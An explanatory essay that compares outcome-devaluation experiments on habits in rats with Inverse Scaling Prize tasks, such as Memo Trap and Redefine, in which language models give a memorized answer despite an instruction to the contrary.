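# Memorized phrases, redefined symbols and altered tasks as tests of habit in language models

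## What is outcome devaluation, and what does it say about habits?

Outcome devaluation is a procedure that psychologists use to tell a habit from an action done for its result. The experimenter trains an animal or a person to do something that earns a reward, then makes the reward worthless and watches whether the action continues. A subject acting for the reward should stop, so an action that continues looks like a habit. The procedure goes back to work with rats at Cambridge around 1980, and psychologists still treat insensitivity to devaluation as the mark of a habit.

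Some tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a similar design. Researchers tell a model to change the last word of a famous saying that appeared many times in its training text, and the model may give the usual ending anyway. Whether this is a habit depends on how language models learn and on what psychologists mean by "habit", which they have not fully settled.

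### The lever experiment

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments with nearly the same design. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, and they received a second kind regardless of whether they pressed it. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other.

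In the devaluation step, as *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes it, the rats ate the sucrose pellets they had earned and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several such pairings they ate far fewer pellets. Adams and Dickinson gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food. (Balleine and colleagues describe the controls differently, as rats whose pellets and illness came at separate times.) The free-food control addresses the possibility that illness might make any rat sluggish at the lever, because both groups had developed an aversion to a food and differed only in whether the lever had ever produced it.

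Finally, the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, in what psychologists call an extinction test. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had earned with the lever pressed less than the controls. A later reacquisition test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a stronger aversion in one group cannot explain why it pressed less.

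The test withholds food because a rat that pressed the lever and got a pellet that now tasted vile would press less next time. That drop would show only that the rat can learn from a fresh bad experience. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a later rat study, poisoned rats pressed just as much as healthy controls while no food came, but less than the controls once pressing delivered food again. The rats had the aversion all along, and a test with food would have hidden the fact that their lever pressing did not depend on it.

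The rat still gets feedback from an empty lever, because it learns that pressing earns nothing. Both groups learn this, so the comparison between them is still fair. Because of this learning, the early presses are the most informative. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots data in which all the animals slowed down as the test went on, whether or not the outcome had been devalued.

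A test can also mislead because the devaluation has not taken hold. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues recount, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then fell ill once. They pressed less only if they tasted the sucrose again before the test and found that they now disliked it. (Robert Rescorla, using different apparatus, got the effect without the second taste.) In Balleine and colleagues' own 2005 experiments, rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse for half of them. One bout of illness reduced the second action, the one closest to the sucrose, but did not reduce the first until the rats tasted the sucrose again. An experimenter who looked only at the first action, before that taste, might have declared it a habit after very little training with sucrose. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and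 colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that goal-directed actions can pass for habits when the devaluation is weak.

### What longer training is expected to do

The rats in the 1981 experiment were pressing to get the food. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if the animal chooses it for its expected result and stops when that result loses its value. For the rats, this requires knowing that pressing brings pellets and whether pellets are still worth having. A habit is a response that a cue triggers regardless of what its result is now worth. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, give the example of a commuter whose usual route is under construction. The commuter sometimes plans a new route and sometimes follows the old one anyway.

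The textbook expectation is that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first found that a response is sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but not after overtraining, and a long series of studies repeated the result. Overtraining can involve a fairly modest number of rewards. In one classic comparison, the moderately trained animals had earned 120 rewards and the overtrained animals 360. The change can also be limited to one response. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice with long training kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but their licking and their checking for the reward stayed sensitive to its value.

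*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes that in many studies the action never became habitual even after extensive training, and cites a classic experiment in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. Habits have been even harder to produce in humans in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, for example, is subtitled "Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction". Repetition seems to make a habit more likely without guaranteeing it, so a count of repetitions is poor evidence of a habit without an outcome devaluation test.

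### Two accounts of what repetition leaves behind

When an action persists after its result has lost its value, something from training must be driving it. Theorists disagree about what that is, and *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes the main division. In the older view, a cue is simply linked to a response. In the view that came from computer science, the cue calls up a stored record of how much reward the response has brought.

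The stored record is a cached value, and it belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards to act so as to collect more of them. A "model-free" learner has no map of what leads to what. It keeps one number for each action in each situation. Morris and Cushman's commuter, on this account, has learned that turning left at a certain junction is good, and has not stored which street the turn leads to. After each action the number moves a little towards the reward that just arrived:

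Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the cached value, r is the reward, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. (The general rule has an extra term for the value of whatever situation comes next. For a single press that ends with a pellet, the term drops out.)

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed that habits need no such record. In their model, an action grows stronger in a situation because the animal has recently taken it there, whether or not it paid. The idea is old. As Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, point out, the psychologist Edward Thorndike is famous for his "law of effect", by which reward strengthens an action, but he also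 stated a "law of exercise", by which mere use does. The rule for a value-free habit is

H ← H + α(a − H)

where H is the strength of the habit and a is 1 if the animal took the action and 0 if it took another one. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, restate the rule in this form and credit the model to Miller and colleagues. They start each strength at 0.5, so that no action has an edge. Reward appears nowhere in the equation.

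Take a rat with both numbers at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and a pellet that counts as a reward of 1.

| Stage | Cached value Q | Habit strength H |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 rewarded press | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| After 10 rewarded presses | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| After 50 rewarded presses | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| After devaluation, away from the lever | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| After 10 further presses with no reward | 0.347 | 0.998 |

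During training, r and a are both 1 on every press, so the two rules make identical updates. Each press moves both learned numbers a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, and after fifty presses they are 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.005, short of it. Devaluation changes neither number, because both rules update only on what happens when the rat acts, and the rat becomes ill without pressing the lever. At the start of the test, a rat that uses either number to decide whether to press will therefore press as often as a rat whose pellets were not devalued.

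The two rules give different results when presses go unrewarded. Each unrewarded press reduces Q by a tenth of its current value, so Q falls to about 0.35 after ten presses, while H keeps rising because the rat is still pressing. Yet the standard devaluation test cannot separate the two accounts, because it looks for a difference between the poisoned rats and the controls, and Q falls at the same rate in both groups. Insensitivity to devaluation shows that the current worth of the outcome is not driving the action, but it doesn't show whether the action is driven by a history of reward or a history of repetition.

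The last row of the table also shows a limitation of H. A rat driven by habit strength alone would forever press a lever that delivered nothing, and it could never have learned to prefer the lever to scratching at the wall. The model therefore also needs a goal-directed system. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, explain that the habit system counts every past action, including those selected by goal-directed control. If the goal-directed system keeps choosing the same action in the same situation, the habit system comes to favour it too and takes over control of the behaviour. They simulate an agent for which action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the odds swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is better, but the habit for A fades only much later, once the agent has been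 choosing B fairly consistently.

People may also store whole sequences of actions, or "chunks". Someone tying a shoelace chooses to tie it but does not weigh each loop, so the steps run automatically even though a goal started them. Morris and Cushman built a choice task in which chunks and cached values predict different behaviour, and found signs of both in the same people. They assumed that cached values correspond to habits, and said their results would need to be reinterpreted if that assumption was wrong.

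### Collins's reanalysis

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) tested the cached-value account on seven datasets from 594 people. Participants saw familiar pictures one at a time and had to learn which of three keys went with each. A block contained two to six pictures, and each picture appeared about ten to fifteen times. The feedback was always truthful in six of the datasets, and usually right but sometimes wrong in the seventh.

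Since every picture had two wrong keys, Collins could count, for each mistake, how often the person had already pressed each wrong key for that picture. Someone who learns from reward should avoid the key that has failed more often. People did so when they had two or three pictures to remember, but with six, the tendency seemed to disappear in four of the five truthful-feedback datasets with six-picture blocks. In two datasets it reversed late in learning in the larger blocks, where people who made a mistake tended to press the wrong key they had pressed more often before.

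Collins explained the pattern with a mixture of two processes:

π = ρ·π(memory) + (1 − ρ)·π(slow)

Here π is the probability of pressing each key and ρ is the weight on working memory, which shrinks when there are more pictures than a person can hold in mind. Working memory learns from a single trial and soon forgets. Collins let the slow process count a failure as anything from 0, which gives an ordinary cached value, to 1, which moves the learned value in the same direction as a success. In the best-fitting model, a failure counted as 1, though the model could still take smaller steps after failures than after successes. The slow process was therefore tracking which key people had pressed for which picture, regardless of the outcome, much as H does.

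In simulations of a simple two-option game, with α at 0.1 for both update rules, the slow process alone performed at chance. When a simple memory determined half of the choice, the slow process came to favour the better option and looked much like a reward learner. People usually repeat the rewarded action, so an observer can easily mistake a record of repetition for a record of reward.

The experiments did not devalue any outcome, and fifteen rounds with a picture is far short of overtraining, so Collins's own term, "habit-like", is suitably cautious. A version of the model that added a cached value as a third process fitted worse, but it could reproduce the pattern of errors, and Collins does not rule it out. Morris and Cushman did find signs of cached values, though in a task where the rewards kept drifting and tracking them was worthwhile.

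Other studies also support value-free learning. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, recorded dopamine in the brains of mice that were learning to go left or right according to a sound. In one region, the tail of the striatum, the signal shrank as the movement became predictable from the sound, and it did not respond significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Stimulating dopamine there biased the mice towards repeating what they had done. Legler and colleagues had 70 people steer a character around a grid to collect points. A blend of reward seeking and a tendency to repeat earlier sequences of moves best fitted their choices, though the tendency varied a good deal from person to person. These results make it likely that repetition by itself strengthens actions in animals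 and people, but it remains open whether habits involve anything more.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Present-day models have billions of weights or more. The basic training task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given text such as "Paris is the capital of", the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows in the text more probable next time. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns spelling, grammar, many facts, and the exact wording of passages that appear often.

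Before the network turns its output into probabilities, it produces a raw score for each candidate token. Training corrects that score in proportion to y − p, where p is the probability the network gave the token and y is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it did not. This correction has the same form as a − H, and it does not depend on whether the sentence was true or useful to anybody. But the likeness is limited. H belongs to one cue and one action, whereas the network uses the same weights for every text, so a correction for one sentence also shifts the predictions for others. The network also learns from tokens that human writers chose, rather than by repeating its own actions.

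The text a user gives a trained model is called the prompt. The model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The weights ordinarily stay fixed throughout, so a request such as "answer in French" changes the input but not what training stored in the weights.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train a base model further on examples of requests with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a human rater or an automatic scorer grades them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Such a model has therefore been trained by reward as well as by prediction, but it receives no reward when it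 answers a user after training.

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what follows, so an early step can change the answer. Users can ask most models to write a chain of thought. A reasoning model is trained to write a long one before it answers, largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

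Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token of training text, so training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. More compute usually means a larger network, more text, or both, and usually leads to better predictions. Developers often train the same design at several sizes, which lets researchers plot task scores against training compute.

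## How can an instruction that contradicts a familiar text serve as a devaluation test?

Memo Trap, a test by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu, closely resembles outcome devaluation. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes this winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they get bigger. The prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and then gives the opening words, "Absence makes the heart grow". The proverb ends in "fonder", so a model that recites it gets the item wrong.

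Here "fonder" is the familiar answer, the one that training text makes most likely, and "heavy" is the instructed answer. Persistence means giving the familiar answer although the prompt makes it wrong. To score an item, McKenzie and colleagues take the probabilities that the model gives to the two endings and rescale them to add up to 1, so other continuations don't count. They point out that a model could be starting a longer sentence that begins with the memorized word and ends differently, and suggest a full stop after each option to exclude this. (The example they print already has the full stops.)

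### How the parts match

| Part of the test | Lever experiment | Memo Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The lever | "Absence makes the heart grow" |
| Trained response | Pressing | "fonder" |
| Training | Many rewarded presses | Many copies of the proverb in the training text |
| Devaluation | Illness after eating the pellets | The instruction to end with "heavy" |
| Test without feedback | The lever delivers nothing | The weights stay fixed |
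| Control | Rats that still like the food they earned | The same opening without the instruction |
| Sign of a habit | Pressing as often as the controls | "fonder" as likely as without the instruction |

Experimenters have used instructions to devalue outcomes for people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which participants learned to respond for rewards. The experimenters then told them that some of the rewards were now worthless. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for the worthless rewards more often than healthy participants did. The Memo Trap prompt differs from that instruction because it specifies which word to produce.

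The test without feedback is cleaner with a language model than with rats because the model's weights are fixed. A rat gradually learns that pressing the lever earns nothing, whereas a tester can give all 936 Memo Trap items to the same unchanged model in any order. Worked examples in the prompt, or earlier items still visible in the conversation, can change the model's answers, but a new conversation removes this influence. The control is also better because the lever experiment needs two groups of rats, which might differ by chance. With a model, the tester can give an identical copy the prompt without the instruction, which Schulz and Scheuber treat as the right baseline for experiments on machines in general.

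McKenzie and colleagues explain Memo Trap by a "strong prior" rather than a habit. A prior is what a reasoner expects before seeing the evidence at hand. In their account, a model draws on both the training text stored in its weights and the text of the prompt, and the task makes the two conflict. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts habitual with goal-directed behaviour, but measures whether models use the abilities they have on a given task. Schulz and Scheuber come closest to the analogy. They define habits by outcome devaluation and propose a devaluation experiment on a language-model agent that has learned from rewards, but they do not discuss memorized sayings. The mapping in the table therefore combines two lines of research that researchers have kept separate, and each part of it needs testing.

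### Why pretraining looks like repetition without reward

Pretraining is the stage in which a network only learns to predict text. Its corrections to token scores resemble the habit rule of Miller and colleagues, and the likeness follows from the loss that training reduces. The network first converts the score zᵢ of each candidate token i into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss is −log p_y, where y is the token that came next in the text. Written out in terms of the scores, it is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The first part has a slope of −1 for the observed token's score and 0 for every other score, and the second has a slope of pᵢ for each score. The total slope is therefore the predicted probability minus 1 for the observed token, and just the predicted probability for the rest, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) states in its preliminaries. A step of size η down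 that slope gives

zᵢ ← zᵢ + η(1[i = y] − pᵢ)

where 1[i = y] is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for all others. As with the habit strengths in the rule that Ger and colleagues use, the score of the word that appeared goes up and the scores of its competitors go down.

Suppose that after "Absence makes the heart grow" a half-trained network gives "fonder" a probability of 0.6, "stronger" 0.3 and "heavy" 0.1. It is then trained on the proverb once more. With the learning rate η at 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the arithmetic easy to follow, the update uses no reward and changes the three scores by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The probabilities become about 0.741, 0.184 and 0.075.

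The two rules differ in that habit strength H has a ceiling of 1, while a score can rise indefinitely, in smaller and smaller steps as the probability nears 1. In a simplified case with only two possible words, the gap between their scores eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so the thousandth copy of a proverb adds far less to the gap than the tenth.

Some researchers would dispute that this training involves no reward. *GFT* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the same loss, is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. In that form, the model samples its own answers and earns 1 for an exact match with the example and 0 otherwise, and training weights each answer by 1/π, where π is the model's probability of giving it. The matching answer comes up with probability π, so the weight cancels that probability and leaves the ordinary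 imitation step. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Beyond Imitation*, proving that such fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. They also recovered a reward for each token from a fine-tuned model and used those rewards to improve it. Both results concern fine-tuning, but *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes pretraining as imitation too.

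The reward in *GFT* is 1 exactly when the answer matches the text, so it adds no information to a record of what the text contained. Likewise, the lever-pressing rat's cached value and habit strength were equal during training because every press earned a pellet. A reward account would predict something different about "fonder" only if two words that followed the same opening equally often had earned different rewards, which cannot happen in pretraining. It can happen once developers add reinforcement learning, because a rater may prefer one of two equally common answers. The comparison with value-free habits therefore fits base models best.

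Shared weights are a bigger departure from the habit rule. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for how a training step on prompt x changes the log-probabilities for another prompt x′:

Δ log π(·|x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the slope derived above. K measures how far the same weight changes move the scores for both prompts, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. In a table of habits with one entry per cue, K would be zero for any two different cues. In a language model, the bare proverb and the proverb with an instruction in front of it share most of their words, so K is presumably large, and training on the first also makes "fonder" more likely after the second. The habit could not persist under the instruction without some carry-over of this kind.

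### Separating familiarity from the effect of the instruction

A model's answer to a Memo Trap item depends on how strongly it favours the familiar answer to begin with and on how far the instruction moves it. Let h be the log-odds of the familiar answer over the instructed answer when the prompt contains no instruction:

h = ln(P(familiar) / P(instructed))

This is the gap between the two scores, z(familiar) − z(instructed), if each answer is a single token. Each copy of the proverb therefore adds to h directly. In the example with three words, it raised the gap between "fonder" and "heavy" by 0.5. Let g be the amount by which the instruction lowers these log-odds. With the instruction present they are h − g, and the chance of persistence is

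P(persistence) = σ(h − g), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose a model choosing between the two endings gives "fonder" 95% of the time without the instruction. The odds are 19 to 1, so h is ln 19, or 2.94. An instruction with a strength of g = 2 divides the odds by e², about 7.4, reducing them to roughly 2.6 to 1, so the model still answers "fonder" 72% of the time. Persistence would fall to 50% at g = h and to about 26% at g = 4. If the tester counts only the more probable ending, as an accuracy score usually does, the item changes from wrong to right at g = h, and an instruction with g = 2 appears to have no effect.

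A score on the instructed prompt alone gives only the difference h − g, and very different models can share it:

| Imaginary model | "fonder" without the instruction | h | g | "fonder" with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 0.94 | 0 | 72% |
| B | 95% | 2.94 | 2 | 72% |
| C | 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.96 | 72% |

The instruction has no effect on model A. It divides model C's odds of reciting the proverb by almost 400, but C has memorized the proverb so well that it usually recites it anyway. If larger models resemble C, and h grows with size a little faster than g, persistence will rise with size even though the larger models respond more strongly to instructions. Only a baseline without the instruction, which corresponds to the control group of rats, can reveal this.

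The prize offered a log-odds metric that would have measured g by recording how much a change of prompt shifted the relative probability of two responses, but none of the winning tasks used it. McKenzie and colleagues warn that this kind of measure can produce a false trend. If the two prompts amount to unrelated tasks, and models improve faster on one than on the other, the difference between them grows with scale for reasons unrelated to the intended effect. They asked contestants for control experiments to rule out irrelevant differences such as prompt length. For Memo Trap, a fair baseline might be a similarly worded request for a quote that doesn't specify the ending. Even then, g would include any effect of the word "heavy" merely appearing in the prompt. A prompt that mentions the word without requesting it could measure that effect.

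Measuring the baseline also requires the model's probabilities rather than sampled answers. If a model answers "fonder" 100 times out of 100, the habit's strength h could be 5 or 15, so the tester cannot tell how strong an instruction must be to overcome it.

Studies of people use similar equations. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, had 60 people press keys to match lit positions on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each press. In some blocks the positions followed a repeating sequence of twelve, and in others their order was close to random. Occasionally two positions lit up, one with an 80% chance of earning a point and the other with a 20% chance, and participants knew which positions had the better odds. Sometimes the next position in the sequence was the one with the worse odds.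 Wagner and colleagues modelled the chance of choosing the better key as σ of a weighted sum of a reward term and a repetition term. They measured repetition by how often a person had made the same press after the same two previous presses. A very simple language model that predicted each token from the two before it would keep the same kind of count.

People chose the better key most often when the sequence led to it, less often in the random blocks, and least often when the sequence led to the other key. The random blocks remove the habit and leave the goal, which is the opposite of the baseline Memo Trap needs. For half of the participants, the choices substantially favoured a model in which the habit's influence changed when it conflicted with the goal, rather than one in which it stayed fixed. For seven participants, they favoured the fixed influence. Habit and goal may therefore interact,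 and h and g could too. For a single saying, σ(h − g) holds by definition, because g is the distance the log-odds moved. It would become a prediction only if g stayed about the same across sayings, which isn't guaranteed.

In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) model choice as a process in which value-free habit strength sets the initial preference, and goals then shift it step by step until one option crosses a threshold. The initial preference corresponds to h and the later drift to g. A strong habit places the initial preference so close to the threshold that goals have little time to shift it.

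### Where the analogy fails

Pretraining has no outcome to devalue. The rats began by pressing a lever for pellets, but a language model never produced "fonder" in order to get something. Devaluing the food also leaves the action itself alone, as *Predictive representations* (2024) points out. The Memo Trap instruction acts on the response directly by making "fonder" a wrong answer, and it names a replacement. Illness after eating pellets removes a reason to press without suggesting anything else to do, so an instruction only to avoid "fonder" would be more similar to it. The experiment by Wagner and colleagues, in which participants had a better option in front of them, is a closer human counterpart to Memo Trap than the rat experiment is. The agent that Schulz and Scheuber propose would first earn rewards for its responses, so it would have a real outcome to devalue. The experimenter could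 then set the reward to zero without saying so, or tell the agent that the reward was worthless.

Melnikoff and colleagues note that habits, unlike passive learning, result from a learner's own past responding. In classical conditioning, a form of passive learning, an animal learns that one event follows another. During pretraining the model predicts text that others wrote, so by this standard its knowledge of the proverb is closer to a dog's expectation of food at the sound of a bell than to a rat's habit of pressing a lever.

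A further difficulty is that the instruction is part of the cue. The lever looks the same to a rat before and after the illness, so a response that depends only on the sight of the lever cannot change. The prompt with the instruction is a different text from the prompt without it, and a network that only mapped texts to next words could map the first to "heavy" and the second to "fonder". *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent along these lines. An internal variable called the intention drives a simulated robot's actions. For habitual behaviour, the program draws the intention from a prior that contains no information about a goal, and for goal-directed behaviour, from a distribution conditioned on the goal. The same network turns the intention into movement in both cases, and the agent can pursue a new goal without further training. The agent learned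 its habits from rewards, so it is not a model of pretraining, but it shows that a learner can be habitual or goal-directed depending on what it is conditioned on.

The training text contains many examples of people following instructions, such as pupils completing exercises and writers making the changes editors ask for. A network that predicts such text well has to make the requested word more probable after a request, and it can learn this from next-token prediction alone. Learning without reward therefore need not produce behaviour that is insensitive to goals, and persistence is not an inevitable result of how these models learn. McKenzie and colleagues consider it plausible that models could learn which contexts call for closer attention to the prompt, but also possible that further training would increase the influence of the pretraining text. A correct answer is hard to interpret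 for the same reason. A model that writes "heavy" may have learned to repeat whatever word follows "ends in the word", which could itself be a habit.

Finally, a model's failure to follow the instruction is evidence of habit only if the model understood it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour, so it begins with standard capability tests. A model that cannot make sense of "a quote that ends in the word" will have a g near zero and look like the most habit-bound of all, much as a rat looks habitual if it has not yet discovered that it dislikes the sucrose. The request is clear to people, since human crowd workers' answers matched the intended ones every time in a sample of at least 50 Memo Trap items. But a small base model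 might fail to follow it even with an opening it had never seen before.

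## What did the Inverse Scaling Prize find with misquoted sayings and redefined symbols?

In most of the model series that McKenzie and colleagues tested on Memo Trap, the smallest model chose the requested ending most often, and accuracy fell with each step up in size. They found similar declines when a prompt redefined a symbol or asked for an exact copy of a sentence containing a mistake. These results come from models of 2022 and 2023. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave the prize tasks to newer reasoning models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and found that longer reasoning did little harm.

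### The contest

The Inverse Scaling Prize ran from June to October 2022 with a prize pool of $250,000. Larger language models do better on most tasks, and *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize* asked the public for exceptions. The organisers suspected that these exceptions often point to a flaw in the training objective or the training data. If learning to predict text teaches a model something its users don't want, more training should teach it more thoroughly. The organisers excluded most tasks that openly ask for something harmful, such as writing propaganda, because larger models would be expected to do them better.

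The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 of them won third prizes. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize, in particular because many of the tasks did not show clearly enough that the failure would matter in real use.

Contestants had to supply at least 300 items and a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models performed on them. A contestant could have kept adjusting a task until the larger GPT-3 models did worse than the smaller ones. To guard against this, the organisers also ran the tasks on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants could not use. Training the models in the contest took from about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²³ operations, and most were base models. "Larger" here means trained with more compute, so DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, counts as larger than its Gopher, with 280 billion, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on much more text.

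The results on held-out models make it unlikely that the winning tasks depend on some quirk of GPT-3, but they don't correct for how the tasks were selected. The contest rewarded tasks that showed inverse scaling, so the winners show that it happens with familiar answers but not how often. Someone who wrote a hundred proverb tasks with no prize in mind might have found a weaker trend.

A task with wrong labels would also show inverse scaling, because better models would disagree with the labels more often. The organisers therefore had crowd workers check a sample from each task. On all four tasks below, the workers agreed with the intended answer every time.

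| Task | Items | Example | Instructed answer | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 936 | End a quote in "heavy", after "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | 1,244 | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 4 | 3 |
| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | Copy a sentence that contains the misspelling "prios" | prios | priors |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 1,428 | End A, B, A, B, A with an unexpected sixth symbol | A | B |

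Each task compares the probabilities of two answers, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. A model that did not understand the items should score close to that, so a score well below 50% means that something is drawing the model towards the wrong answer.

### Memo Trap

Most Memo Trap items ask for a new ending to a well-known line. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) uses four Memo Trap tasks, including proverb completion. In another part of the set, a model that relies on memorized text can reproduce racist Jim Crow laws even though the prompt asks for a positive statement.

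Accuracy fell steadily with model size in most series. The exceptions were Meta's OPT, which fluctuated slightly, and Google's PaLM. Both rose slightly at their largest sizes but still went from above chance to below it overall. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. An early version of GPT-4 with further training on human feedback also scored below chance.

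McKenzie and colleagues conclude from the similar trends that the effect does not depend on the particular training text or on common differences in how companies train models. Their conclusion is plausible for proverbs, because any large collection of web text will contain them many times.

They also tested Anthropic's base models at 15 points during training, from about 34 million tokens to 400 billion. Small models got better at Memo Trap as training went on, while large ones improved, then got worse. In the previous section's notation, the instruction's effect g may grow first, as the model learns to use the words in its prompt, before the strength h of the memorized proverb overtakes it. Without a baseline, the accuracy scores cannot confirm this.

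Some runs put up to 72 worked examples in the prompt. For Anthropic's base models, the examples raised Memo Trap accuracy at every size, but accuracy still turned downwards as the models got larger. Worked examples make the request much clearer, so confusion about it probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Redefine

Xudong Shen's task redefines a common symbol or word, and the model then has to answer a simple question about it. Shen expected larger models to be more confident of the usual meanings and so have more trouble setting them aside.

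Redefine is closer to outcome devaluation than Memo Trap is, because its prompt changes a fact about π without stating the answer, so the model has to work it out.

The results were noisier than for Memo Trap but showed the same trend. In every series, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest model did worse than the smallest. More than half of the series ended at or below chance, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the two largest models with known training compute. A score at chance is weaker evidence of persistence than a score below it, because a model at 50% might give the familiar answer on half of the items and the instructed answer on the rest, or it might have no preference on any of them.

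The smallest models did surprisingly well. Some had only a few million weights, and it is hard to believe that they reasoned about a redefined constant. More likely, they repeated what was already in the prompt, which language models readily learn to do. The prompt contains the digit 4, as part of 462, but not the digit 3. If so, the small models were not overriding the usual meaning of π, because they barely knew it. The same explanation applies to Memo Trap, where the prompt contains "heavy" but not "fonder". A high score from a very small model is therefore poor evidence of flexibility, and larger models score lower partly because they have learned the familiar answer.

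### Resisting Correction

Joe Cavanagh, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Derik Kauffman submitted this task, in which the model only has to copy text. The prompt contains an instruction to repeat each input and two ordinary sentences with correct copies. A third sentence contains something unusual, and its copy stops just before that point. In the printed example, the third sentence is a prediction that larger language models "will follow prios over directions", and the model must choose between "prios" and "priors".

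The three contestants' first-round entry used famous quotations with changed endings. For the second round they added spelling and grammatical errors, such as a plural in place of a singular, which made the task broader than Memo Trap. No model can have memorized "We suspect that larger language models will follow priors" from many copies, so when a model corrects a typo in that sentence, it is relying on how writers nearly always spell the word, not on a memorized text.

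Small models usually copied the odd word correctly, but larger ones failed more often. OPT, PaLM and DeepMind's models showed signs of recovery at larger sizes, but only Chinchilla did better at its largest size than at its smallest. The decline was stronger in two series of models that were further trained on human judgements. This surprised McKenzie and colleagues, because that training is meant to make models follow instructions.

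Adding worked examples improved accuracy up to a point, but with the two largest numbers of examples, accuracy fell again in all three series tested this way. The authors call this result unexpected and do not explain it. It is some evidence against the idea that a model persists in a habit only because the prompt has not made the task clear enough.

### Pattern Match Suppression

Tomasz Korbak's task asks for a sequence that alternates between two symbols but ends unexpectedly. After A, B, A, B, A, the correct next symbol is another A. The five alternating symbols in the prompt are enough to make B likely, even if the model never saw this particular sequence in training. The task therefore tests the influence of a pattern in the prompt rather than one memorized through repetition in training.

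Training gives models a general ability to continue patterns. McKenzie and colleagues point to earlier research on "induction heads", components of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In the example, B has already followed A twice, so an induction head would make B more likely again. The model has to suppress that copying to answer correctly.

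Every model did badly. In every series except GPT-3, the smallest models got at least a few items right. Among the larger models, only the two versions of GPT-4 and a GPT-3 series that OpenAI had trained further on highly rated answers scored above zero. In Anthropic's base models, accuracy dropped sharply after about a billion tokens of training, though the drop came later in the smallest one. Smaller models may have scored better only because they were worse at detecting the pattern.

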